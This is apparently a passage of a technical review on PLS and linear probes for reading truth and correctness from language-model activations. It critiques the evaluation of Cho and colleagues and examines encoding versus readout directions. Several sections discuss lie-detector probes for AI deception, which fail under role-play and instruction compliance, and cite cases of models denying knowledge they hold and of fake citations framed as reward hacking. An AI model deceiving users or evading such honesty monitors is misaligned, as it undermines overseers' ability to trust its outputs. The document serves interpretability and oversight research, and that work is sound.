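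A more likely reason is that the LDA baseline had no regularisation. The paper mentions no shrinkage, and scikit-learn, the library they used, applies none by default. Their implementation notes give 640 to 1,280 activations per data set, so four of the five folds together contain at most 1,024. That is close to the number of coordinates in the GPT-2 models. Unregularised LDA does worst when the two numbers are close, because the covariance matrix is then barely invertible. For normally distributed classes, errors in the estimated covariance matrix multiply the separation between the classes by roughly √(1 − d/n), where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of activations. With 768 coordinates and 1,024 activations, this factor is one half.

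The results fit this explanation. LDA trails five-component PLS by 0.22 on GPT-2 but by only 0.08 on Qwen2-7B, which has far more coordinates than there were training examples. With a strong enough penalty, LDA on standardised coordinates would roughly match one-component PLS. These figures are therefore a reason to avoid unregularised LDA, but they don't show that PLS beats suitably regularised LDA.

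### The number of components

In the main sweep over K, every model's AUC peaked between 2 and 8 components and then fell. GPT-2's AUC fell from 0.758 with 3 components to 0.621 with 32. Llama-3.1-8B's peaked at 0.931 with 2 components and fell to 0.890 with 32.

The exact number of components (K) at which the AUC peaks is uncertain. In the table, GPT-2 does slightly better with 5 components than it did at its peak of 3 in the sweep, and in a further experiment Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.929 with 12. The standard deviation of the AUC across folds was typically 0.01 to 0.04, so small differences near the peak mean little. When Cho and colleagues chose K by nested cross-validation, they got values from 5 to 8, and the AUC for Qwen2-7B was 0.905, compared with 0.910 for a fixed K of 8.

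The choice of layer matters far more than the number of components. With five components on Mistral-7B, the AUC rises from 0.52 at the bottom of the network to 0.92 at layer 23. At that layer, going from one component to five raises the AUC by only 0.06.

Cho and colleagues take the fall in AUC after the peak as evidence that correctness occupies few dimensions. If it were spread over many directions, they argue, extra components would do no harm. But overfitting would produce the same curve. When examples outnumber coordinates, PLS approaches the direction of unregularised LDA as the number of components, K, grows. For GPT-2, AUC falls from 0.758 to 0.621 as components are added, and with enough of them it would reach roughly the 0.549 of LDA. AUC would also fall for a concept spread over many weak directions if there were too few labels to estimate those directions well.

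Repeating the sweep with several times as many labels would help distinguish these explanations, because overfitting should then begin at a higher K. Even then, the best K would not be the dimension of the concept, because it depends on how the variance of the activations is distributed, as Lenartowicz and Plisiecki point out.

### From ten labels to four hundred

To test PLS with scarce labels, Cho and colleagues refitted it on small samples and assigned each new answer to the class with the nearer average score. On Qwen2-7B, this gave an AUC of 0.638 with 10 labels, 0.780 with 25 and 0.907 with 400. The AUC of logistic regression was within 0.005 of that of PLS with up to 100 labels and slightly lower with 400, at 0.894. On GPT-2, the AUC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100.

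According to the paper's abstract, 25 labels recover 90% of the full-data AUC on GPT-2. This makes the result sound better than it is, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. With 25 labels, the gain over guessing is about 70% of the gain with the full data. The figure for Qwen2-7B is similar if we use its AUC at 400 labels as the maximum.

The AUC of 0.78 from 25 labels is still much better than the worst case. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.907 means that the class averages lie about 1.87 standard deviations apart. With equal noise in all 3,584 directions, the formula for the difference of means predicts an AUC of about 0.54 from 25 labels. An AUC of 0.78 would correspond to noise in only about 40 directions. This estimate is rough, because the formula describes one component and the experiment used several. With noise in 40 directions, the formula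 predicts an AUC of 0.71 from 10 labels, but the observed value was 0.638. Even so, the estimate suggests that the effective dimension of this layer is far below its number of coordinates.

Two features of the experiment may make the task easier than it would be for a researcher with only 25 labels. If the labelled answers come in pairs that share a question, the question's contribution to both activations cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other. In most data sets, each text has its own topic, and the differences in topic add noise. Cho and colleagues also probably ran the sweep at the layer that had done best with all the labels, while a researcher with only 25 would have to use those to choose the layer too.

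### PLS against a probe on all coordinates

According to the abstract, classifying by the nearer of two class averages in a PLS subspace matches a trained linear probe. On nine models, this rule came within 0.02 of a logistic regression. However, the logistic regression was trained on the same PLS scores, so the experiment compares two ways of using those scores. It doesn't show that PLS keeps all the information a probe could use.

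The better comparison is with logistic regression on all coordinates, which had a higher AUC than PLS on nine of the eleven models. For Qwen2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.94, while the best PLS score in the sweep over K was 0.896. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, where PLS with two components scored 0.931 and logistic regression scored 0.923.

Both methods used five folds grouped by question, but the gap between PLS and the full probe depends on which PLS result is used. For Qwen2-7B, PLS reached an AUC of 0.896 in the sweep, 0.916 with five components in the comparison with LDA, and 0.929 with twelve components at layer 20. The full probe reached 0.94 at the same layer, so the gap there is only about 0.01, and the full probe's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.02 across folds. Comparing the two methods fold by fold would measure the gap more precisely. The full probe also used the same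 penalty setting for every model, so tuning might have improved it.

On Qwen2-7B, the nearest-average rule scored 0.842 on the standardised coordinates and 0.913 on eight PLS scores. The difference between the class averages lies entirely along the first PLS weight vector, so an orthogonal projection onto the PLS subspace would leave it unchanged. The gain must come from how PLS computes its scores, which makes them uncorrelated. This conflicts with Cho and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the rule's success, that correctness is a "mean shift" and that methods which model covariance therefore gain nothing.

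In the four-statement example, applying the nearest-average rule to the two PLS scores gives a − 0.49b, about halfway between the difference of means, a, and least squares, a − b. PLS has therefore corrected for much of the covariance before the rule is applied. The mean shift is also expected, given the theorem of Belrose and colleagues on equal class averages.

### Wording and the model's own answers

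These probes may all be detecting how the answers are written rather than whether they are correct. To test this, Cho and colleagues made five versions of each answer by adding openings such as "Simply put". A probe trained on the original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. In the PLS subspace, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer.

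This rules out a probe that depends on the opening words, but the rest of the answer stays the same in every version. Any difference in style between the correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA would therefore remain, and there may be one. When the team looked at features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, those associated with incorrect answers included hedging language, and those associated with correct answers included names and numbers. The correlations were weak, at most 0.24. The team also controlled for answer length and found that it did not explain the results.

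A more serious limitation is that the model did not write the answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a five-component PLS probe of Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.957 on ready-made answers but only 0.688 on the letters the model chose itself. Cho and colleagues therefore present their main figures as evidence of where a model encodes correctness, not as the performance to expect from a hallucination detector. They also tried free-form answers, but their two automatic judges disagreed too often about which were correct.

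The latest version also narrows the claim that activations reveal more than the model's outputs do. On TruthfulQA, measures based on outputs, such as the probability the model gives to an answer being true, had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64, far below the probes. On standard question-answering data, the two approaches performed about equally well. TruthfulQA was built around confident errors, where one would expect a model's stated confidence to be least useful.

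### Transfer to other data sets

The strongest evidence for PLS over a full probe comes from transfer to other datasets. Cho and colleagues trained both probes on TruthfulQA activations from Qwen2-7B and tested them on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims to verify (FEVER).

| Probe trained on TruthfulQA | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
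| All 3,584 coordinates | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Five PLS components | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

They suggest that the full probe learns patterns specific to TruthfulQA, which PLS discards. This is plausible, because five components allow much less freedom to fit the training data. A stronger penalty on the full probe might have the same effect, but the experiment used only one penalty and one model. Elsewhere the paper reports a probe of Qwen2-7B that scored 0.901 on TruthfulQA and had transfer AUCs of 0.676, 0.682 and 0.720 on the same three data sets. PLS with five components would score lower than that probe on two of the three. The advantage of PLS in transfer is therefore not yet established, but it is worth testing again.

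The probes did worse than chance when transferred to HaluEval, a collection of hallucinations generated by a language model, with an AUC of 0.24 for Qwen2-7B and 0.18 for Llama-3.2-1B. Reversing the sign of the Qwen2-7B probe would give 0.76, so its direction carries information about HaluEval's labels, but with the opposite sign. Cho and colleagues suggest that misconceptions and failures of generation leave opposite traces in the activations.

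A difference in writing style could also explain the reversal. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.977 even on GPT-2, whose activations gave only 0.732 on TruthfulQA. A model with 124 million parameters is unlikely to encode enough facts for that, so HaluEval's hallucinations probably have some superficial property that distinguishes them. If the same property is more common among correct answers in TruthfulQA, a probe trained there would tend to score HaluEval's hallucinations as correct.

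Training one probe on several data sets together raised the AUC considerably. In the latest version, probes trained on a single data set transferred with AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66, while joint training gave 0.73 to 0.91 on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of false statement, but a probe trained on all the domains did well on each. A single direction can therefore work on several data sets, but it may not work on one that wasn't used in training.

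*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports less encouraging results for PLS. It fitted two-component PLS to the activations behind generated answers, using an automatic score of factual consistency as the label. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separated when the training and test data came from the same source. The separation mostly disappeared when PLS was trained on a different task, even though linear probes trained on each task separately could perform well. Reducing the activations to a few PLS components is therefore not enough to isolate a signal of correctness shared by all tasks. The comparison was visual and used only two components, so it doesn't show whether five components transfer better than a full probe.

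Ordinary probes have the same difficulty. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that transfer worked only between probes with similar directions. Noise can also make two estimates of the same direction differ, but each estimate should then do about as well on the other task as on its own. In a pre-registered experiment, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applied a general truthfulness probe to invented citations and got an AUC of 0.434. A probe trained on citations scored 0.453 higher, although it may have detected how difficult the questions were.

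The prompt can also affect how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one type of arithmetic problem transferred only weakly to factual statements. When the prompt told the model to assess whether each statement was true, the mean AUC rose to 0.96, but probes still failed to transfer to harder tasks.

Successful transfer between subjects can also be misleading. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and film actors, and then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The model's judgement usually agreed with the facts, so a probe for one would also work for the other. Lu therefore looked at the cases where they conflicted. In all eight tests across subjects, a difference-of-means probe trained only on actual correctness tended to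 rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above correct answers that it had judged wrong. The signal that transferred between mathematics and films was closer to the model's judgement of its answer than to actual correctness.

### Steering, erasure and alignment search

Cho and colleagues also tried to show that the models use the directions they found. They ran three kinds of experiment, which support different conclusions.

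In the steering experiment, they added a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation at every token while the model wrote its answers. According to the main text, the direction came from the weights of the logistic regression, so the result is not evidence about a PLS component. In the appendix, they call it a "PLS direction" when describing the five other models they steered, so it is unclear which method produced the direction for those models. They fitted the direction on 200 questions and measured the error rate on the remaining 617.

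On Qwen2-7B, the error rate differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions along the probe. Pushing along random directions or directions orthogonal to the probe changed it by less than one point. The abstract reports a shift of 9.1 points on six models, but the effects ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points and averaged 6.8.

The weakest result, on Gemma-2-2B, is hard to distinguish from noise. The 2.8-point change in error rate is about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples, and the random and orthogonal controls moved it 3.1 and 4.5 points in the other direction. Answers counted as correct if they shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones, so steering could have improved the score just by changing the wording. Still, the larger effects are reasonable evidence that moving activations along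 the probe's direction changes what some models write.

In the erasure experiment, removing a learned direction from the activations lowered the AUC on Qwen2-7B from 0.908 to 0.505. Like the similar result of Lee and colleagues, this shows that the edit stopped linear probes from working, but it doesn't show that the model needs the direction. A second erasure method repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction. After 32 rounds, the AUC on Qwen2-7B was still 0.75. This is some evidence against the idea that only a handful of directions carry the signal, though the classifiers may have been so noisy that removing their directions left much of the signal in place.

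The third method, distributed alignment search, is the only one that limits the number of dimensions. It learns a small subspace in which swapping the activations of a correct and an incorrect answer reverses a prediction. It worked best with one to five dimensions on all five models tested. On Qwen2-7B, a single dimension gave an AUC of 0.909, close to the 0.916 that PLS reached with five components.

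Cho and colleagues describe these as causal dimensions. However, they ran the search on stored activations, and the swaps reversed the prediction of a classifier trained on those activations. The language model's remaining layers never processed the swapped activations. The limit of five therefore applies to the number of dimensions the classifier needs, and the number the language model uses remains unknown.

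## What the first component represents

The experiments on correct answers measured how well PLS directions predict a label. A direction that predicts the label perfectly may still differ from the direction that represents the concept. For the four statements, the best predictor was a − b, although coordinate b contains no information about truth.

### Readout and encoding directions

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem for brain-signal decoding in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which distinguishes "filters" from "patterns". A filter, or readout direction, is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the measurements. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. For a probe, the pattern corresponds to the encoding direction, in which activations move when the concept changes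 and all else stays fixed. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. A classifier can put a large weight on a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat, because subtracting the heartbeat cleans up the other sensors.

The four statements have the same structure. Each activation is

(a, b) = y(1, 0) + z(2, 2)

where y is truth and z is topic. Changing truth while the topic stays fixed moves the activation along (1, 0), so this is the encoding direction, and it is also the first PLS component. The best readout is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the topic's direction and therefore ignores the topic. The first component is the truer account of how the network stores truth, but its R² is only 0.2, compared with 1 for the readout.

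The difference matters when a researcher edits activations. Adding (1, 0) raises truth by 1 without changing the topic, z. Adding (1, −1) raises truth by 2 but also lowers z by 0.5, because b can only fall if z does.

Haufe and colleagues convert a readout into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the example, X′X(1, −1) = (20 − 16, 16 − 16) = (4, 0), which points along (1, 0). The coefficients b of any least-squares probe satisfy X′Xb = X′y, so converting them gives X′y, the first PLS direction. So a researcher who wants the probe's pattern can compute the first component directly, without fitting the probe.

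In a larger problem, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 sensors that were 10% signal, 60% an unrelated distractor and 30% noise. They fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 measurements and repeated this 100 times. The weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty. The regressions all put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid where the signal was absent, consistently enough to pass a significance test. The patterns converted from the weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, as did the plain covariance of each sensor with the label.

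The correlation of each sensor with the label did worse, at 0.87, because it drops wherever the distractor adds variance. With standardised columns, the first PLS weights are these correlations. Dividing each weight by its column's standard deviation gives a readout of raw activations. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead gives a displacement to add to raw activations, which is the difference of means.

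### Concepts that correlate with the label

In the four statements, truth and topic are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that a network encodes two concepts along perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1, that both concepts have a variance of 1, and that they correlate at r in the training data. The covariance of the activations with the first concept is then

u₁ + r·u₂

and this is where the first component points. At r = 0.6, which for two balanced yes-or-no concepts means that they agree in 80% of the examples, its cosine with u₁ is 0.86. The first component for the second concept is r·u₁ + u₂, and the cosine between the two components is 0.88. A researcher who compared them would conclude that the network stores the two concepts in nearly the same place, when it stores them at right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes this problem for concept directions in general: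 when researchers compute each one separately, correlations in the training data can make them overlap.

Here least squares recovers u₁ better than the first component does. Without noise, a well-estimated least-squares probe removes u₂ and points exactly along u₁. Noise reduces this advantage because the second concept then helps predict the first, so the probe gives u₂ some weight. If the noise in each direction has the same variance as the concepts, the least-squares direction has a cosine of 0.94 with u₁. At r = 1 the advantage disappears, because no method can distinguish two concepts that never differ in the training data.

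Many weak correlations can turn the first component as far from u₁ as one strong correlation can. For example, ten further concepts would turn it 44° away if their directions were perpendicular to u₁ and to each other, and if the concepts were uncorrelated with each other and each correlated at 0.3 with the label.

To find the general condition, write each activation as x = y·e + v, where e is the encoding direction and v is everything else that varies. Then

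cov(x, y) = var(y)·e + cov(v, y)

The first component is the encoding direction e only if everything else that varies, v, is uncorrelated with the label y, or if cov(v, y) happens to point along e. This assumes unscaled columns and enough labels to estimate the covariance well.

We cannot tell from the activations and labels alone whether the condition holds, so a researcher has to change the data to learn more. If we subtract from each activation the part that the covariance assigns to the label, the remainder has zero covariance with the label, whatever the true e is. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about the brain. Two processes may be active together because the brain works that way or because the experimenter's stimuli happened to go together, and data analysis cannot distinguish these cases. Their conversion does not help either, because it assumes that the remainder is uncorrelated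 with the signal.

### Coordinates with very large variance

Because PLS favours directions with high variance, a coordinate with a very large spread can dominate the first component. Suppose a concept moves activations by 1 in either direction along u, and an unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05 with the label. That coordinate contributes 5 to the covariance and the concept contributes 1, so the first component has a cosine of 0.2 with u. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the correlation is real.

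Such coordinates are common in some language models and almost absent in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B stayed below about 40. In layers with very large values, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds of components.

According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), the largest activations persist almost unchanged from layer to layer and act like constants that the network adds. Centring removes constants, so these activations can distort the first component only to the extent that they vary.

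Even without extreme coordinates, the concept often accounts for little of the variance in the activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the truth direction accounted for between 0.5% and 17% of the variance at one layer, depending on the task. The perpendicular direction with the most variance accounted for 9% to 36%, and for 28% in the task where the truth direction was weakest. If that perpendicular direction had a correlation of just 0.13 with truth, it would contribute as much to the first component as the truth direction does.

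Gemma-3-12B probably shows this effect. Sadeghi and Becker report that its activations have a length of about 40,000 at the layer they studied, compared with about 10 and 40 in the LLaMA and Qwen models. Gemma's difference of means barely separated true from false answers, with an AUC of 0.60, while a direction corrected for covariance reached 0.97. Adding the difference of means to the activations still moved the model towards true answers. They conclude that a large part of the difference of means neither predicts the concept nor affects the output.

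They found further support by transferring the other two models' sentiment directions into Gemma, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred directions steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own difference of means, despite having cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with it. Most of the length of Gemma's difference of means therefore seems to come from something other than sentiment.

Standardising the columns reduces the problem when the large variance is in a few coordinates, as with GPT-2 in the experiments of Cho and colleagues. It helps much less when the variance lies along a direction spread over many coordinates. Standardising also produces a readout, and converting it back into a displacement restores the original problem. Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at correlations when recordings contain large artefacts, although they note that the covariance is not technically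 wrong, because the artefact does vary with the label.

### Concepts that do not lie along a line

An encoding direction exists only if the concept moves activations along a straight line. Suppose a network places the twelve months evenly around a circle, so that December is next to January, and a researcher trains PLS to predict the month's number from 1 to 12. The first component has a fairly high R² of 0.63, but the probe predicts 5.5 for January and 7.5 for December instead of 1 and 12.

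The component runs across the circle, from between March and April to between September and October. If the calendar year began in April, PLS would find a direction rotated by 90° in the same network. The direction therefore depends on where the numbering starts as much as on how the network represents months. Adding components would not help, because the circle has equal variance in both directions and PLS stops after one component.

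Partial least squares can miss a yes-or-no concept. If half the positive examples lie at −1 along some direction, half lie at 1, and the negative examples lie at 0, both classes have the same average. This might happen for "expresses a strong opinion" along a direction for sentiment. There is then no first component, even though a curved boundary would separate the classes perfectly.

### Evidence on the difference of means

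Whether the first component is closer to the encoding direction in real networks depends on which of these conditions hold, so researchers have had to test it.

In the most direct test, on image networks, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (*Navigating Neural Space*, 2022) made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of a skin lesion. The change in activations within each pair gave them the true encoding direction. They compared this direction with the difference of means and with the weights of a support vector machine. As in the four statements, the difference of means had the higher cosine with the true direction, but the support vector machine separated the classes better. This held in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three data sets.

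For language models, the early evidence came from Marks and Tegmark. They argued that when a second feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference, just as the readout (1, −1) does. To test the directions, they prompted LLaMA-2 models to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" true or false, and shifted the activations along the direction of a probe trained on other material. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect on the label, and 1 means it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones true, or the reverse.

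| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
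| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means had a far larger effect than logistic regression in the smaller model. This advantage mostly shrank in the larger model, where logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false after training on cities.

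Part of the advantage may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the size of the shifts. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. For the difference of means, the shift is the full distance between the two averages. For a logistic direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the difference of means, the shift is half as long and moves the activations a quarter as far along the difference of means.

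A direction can have a large causal effect on a model's answers about truth without representing truth, as in the last two rows. Those probes were trained on nonfactual text and learned to tell probable from improbable words, but the difference of means considerably changed the model's answers about truth. Marks and Tegmark found this puzzling, and suggest that it may be because true statements in the Spanish test set are nearly always the probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95.

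Sadeghi and Becker (2026) made a fairer comparison by adjusting the shift along each direction so that all the shifts disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Their directions ranged from a covariance-corrected probe to the difference of means. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did. The same held in 59 of 60 cases when they varied the layer. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

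The difference of means was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, and a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% larger effect than the difference of means. Most of this gain came from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the gain shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models. The results support starting from the first component to change a model's behaviour, but not treating it as the exact encoding direction.

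### Lie detectors that respond to something else

Research on lie detection gives the clearest examples of correlated concepts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, most of them logistic regressions, on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

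Most of the probes at first had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the false answers all came with a role-playing prompt and the true ones with a neutral prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same role-playing prompt. They also built a test in which the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the correct one breaks it. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the wrong answer is "[11]" and the correct one is "(13)".

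| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role-playing prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, with negations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
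| Statements, plus questions demanding a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The AUC of 0.03 means that the probe ranked nearly all the wrong answers that obeyed the instruction above the correct ones that did not, which is strong evidence that it responds to something other than truth. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked truthful answers below false ones in the first test. Probes likely do poorly here because models learn both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two usually occur together in the data.

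None of these probes used PLS, but its first component would not separate compliance from truth if the two always went together in the training data. It would contain both in full, as would the least-squares direction.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one set of lies and tested them on four other kinds in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The difference-of-means probe had an average AUC of 0.41 over two layers. It did worst, with AUCs of 0.14 and 0.19, when the model denied knowing something dangerous that it did know. Logistic regression did no better there, at 0.14 and 0.13.

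AUCs this far below 0.5 suggest that the probes picked up a property that accompanied lying in the training data and honesty in the test data. A curved encoding of lying does not seem to be the reason, since a classifier that could also use products of coordinates did worse, averaging 0.42 overall compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

### Balanced data, pairs and several data sets

The most direct remedy is to balance the data so that a suspect property is equally common in both classes. The property then has zero correlation with the label and drops out of the first component. Marks and Tegmark did this by adding negated statements. In their statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.85. In the negated versions it was −0.63, because "France" is the most probable word after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement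 false. If the two sets were mixed equally and the probability of the text had a similar spread in each, the correlation would be about 0.11. Probes trained on both kinds of statement also worked better on other data sets.

Balancing removes only the properties that someone has thought of. The probe in the first row of the table was trained on statements balanced by negation, but it still tracked compliance instead of truth. Balancing also needs many labeled examples. Five yes-or-no properties have 32 combinations, so 100 examples would leave one or two per class for each combination.

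Paired data, as in TruthfulQA, controls for many properties at once, including ones nobody has listed, because whatever the two answers to a question share cancels in the difference of means. But pairing cannot remove a property that consistently changes with the concept within the pairs. The fourth probe in the table was trained on nearly 130,000 replies, in which the truthful and dishonest versions shared a prompt, and it had the worst score on the compliance test.

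Combining several data sets helps when each has its own accidental correlations. If these correlations are independent and similar in size, their average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of data sets, while the shared concept remains. Any property that accompanies the concept in every data set also remains.

When data sets are combined, one whose classes lie twice as far apart counts twice as much in the pooled difference of means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied models given conflicting instructions, similarly found that the conflicts that displaced activations most dominated a pooled logistic regression probe. Training a probe on each conflict and averaging their directions with equal weight gave better steering. The equivalent for PLS is to compute the first component separately on each data set, scale each to length 1 and average them. This gives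 small data sets the same influence as large ones, so a direction estimated from very few labels can add a lot of noise.

Von Klinski and colleagues also added examples in which the usual correlation reverses. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and labelled the answers by their factual correctness. The resulting probe is the last in the table. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break that correlation. Its AUC of 0.98 under role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-played characters.

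A probe can pass all the known tests and still fail. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" had nearly perfect scores on the tests for compliance, how likely the answer was, and what the character believed, but its AUC was 0.17 under the shared role-playing prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that there are further correlated properties they have not identified.

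## Why later components are not separate features

If a PLS probe works best with five components, it does not follow that the network represents the concept along five directions, or that each direction should have a name. The argument for this has three premises.

1. A probe's predictions depend only on the space that its components span, and many other sets of directions span the same space.
2. The order of the components, and the lack of correlation between their scores, come from the algorithm and not from the network.
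3. When activation coordinates are correlated, PLS can need several components for a concept that lies along a single direction, because the later components correct the first.

If all three hold, neither the number of components nor the direction of a later one is evidence of a separate feature. A later component might still coincide with a feature, but showing that takes other evidence.

### Other directions predict equally well

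In the four-statement example, PLS finds the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating this pair by 45° gives, ignoring signs, (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Scores along (1, −1)/√2 are proportional to a − b, which is truth. Scores along (1, 1)/√2 are proportional to a + b = y + 4z, which is mostly topic. A regression on the original pair or any rotation of it predicts truth exactly, so the labels don't determine which pair to use.

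Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove this for any number of components. Let T hold the scores, β the slopes of a least-squares regression on them, and Q a rotation. A regression on the rotated scores TQ has slopes Q′β, so its predictions are

TQQ′β = Tβ

because QQ′ rotates and then rotates back. The same holds on new data, so any test that uses only the predictions gives the same p-value before and after a rotation. A significant result for a set of components therefore supports the space they span and says nothing in favour of one axis within it. Ridge regression on the scores has the same property, because its penalty treats all directions alike. The lasso lacks it, since the sum of absolute coefficients changes when the axes turn.

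Identifying particular axes requires further assumptions. *Probabilistic partial least squares model* (2017) treats the measurements and the outcomes as noisy products of a few hidden variables. It proves that the data determine the axes, up to sign, if the axes are orthogonal and the association between measurements and outcomes gets strictly weaker from one axis to the next. Nothing guarantees that a network's features meet these conditions. *Identifiability and improper solutions in the probabilistic partial least squares regression* (2025) studies a related model and finds that with a single outcome, as in a probe for one concept, the data can determine the model only if the hidden space shared by measurements and outcome has one dimension.

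### What the algorithm decides

In the version of PLS described so far, deflation makes each component's scores uncorrelated with all earlier ones. Harald Martens's alternative version uses the same weight vectors and makes the same predictions, but applies every weight vector to the original activations. Kemsley and Tapp (2009) point out in *OPLS filtered data can be obtained directly from non‐orthogonalized PLS1* that only the first score in this version is correlated with the label. This is because the weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and the first one points along X′y, so every later weight vector w has w′X′y = 0.

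For the four statements, the second score is 0.8a − b in the standard version and −b in Martens's. The standard second component accounts for 80% of the variance in truth, while Martens's accounts for none of it by itself. But a regression on both scores gives a − b in either version. So how closely a later component appears to be related to the concept depends on which algorithm the software uses.

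Even within the standard version, the second component's weights and loadings suggest a different name from its scores. The weights and loadings lie entirely on b, a coordinate that contains only topic, which suggests calling the component "topic". But the scores equal 0.8y − 0.4z, which has a correlation of 0.89 with truth and −0.45 with topic, so "truth" seems a better name. The direction that produces these scores from the original activations, (0.8, −1), matches neither the direction in which truth moves the activations nor the one in which topic does. The component makes sense only as a correction that removes topic from the first component's prediction and supplies the missing truth.

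### One concept, several components

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give a small example of why such corrections are necessary. Two coordinates each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The label is the first coordinate plus independent noise, so the best readout is the single direction (1, 0). The second coordinate also covaries with the label, half as strongly, because it correlates with the first. With unlimited data, the first PLS component therefore points along (2, 1) and captures 89% of the predictable variance. The second component points along (1, −2). Adding it to twice the first gives (5, 0), which removes the unwanted second coordinate.

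With unlimited data, PLS matches the least-squares solution once it has one component for each distinct variance among the principal directions that covary with the label. In this example, the activations have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 along their principal directions, so PLS needs two components. A layer with thousands of distinct variances could need thousands of components for an exact match, though a few often come close. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) analyses how the remaining gap depends on the distribution of these variances.

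A chemical example shows this without simulated concepts. In *Are O-PLS Models Really More Interpretable?*, Wise and Shaver (2013) fitted PLS to near-infrared spectra of artificial gasoline to predict its heptane concentration. The gasoline was mixed from five chemicals, including heptane, in known concentrations.

| Component | Share of the variance in the spectra | Share of the variance in heptane |
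|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.17% | 8.36% |
| 2 | 7.40% | 7.19% |
| 3 | 0.93% | 32.81% |
| 4 | 0.46% | 26.18% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 24.90% |

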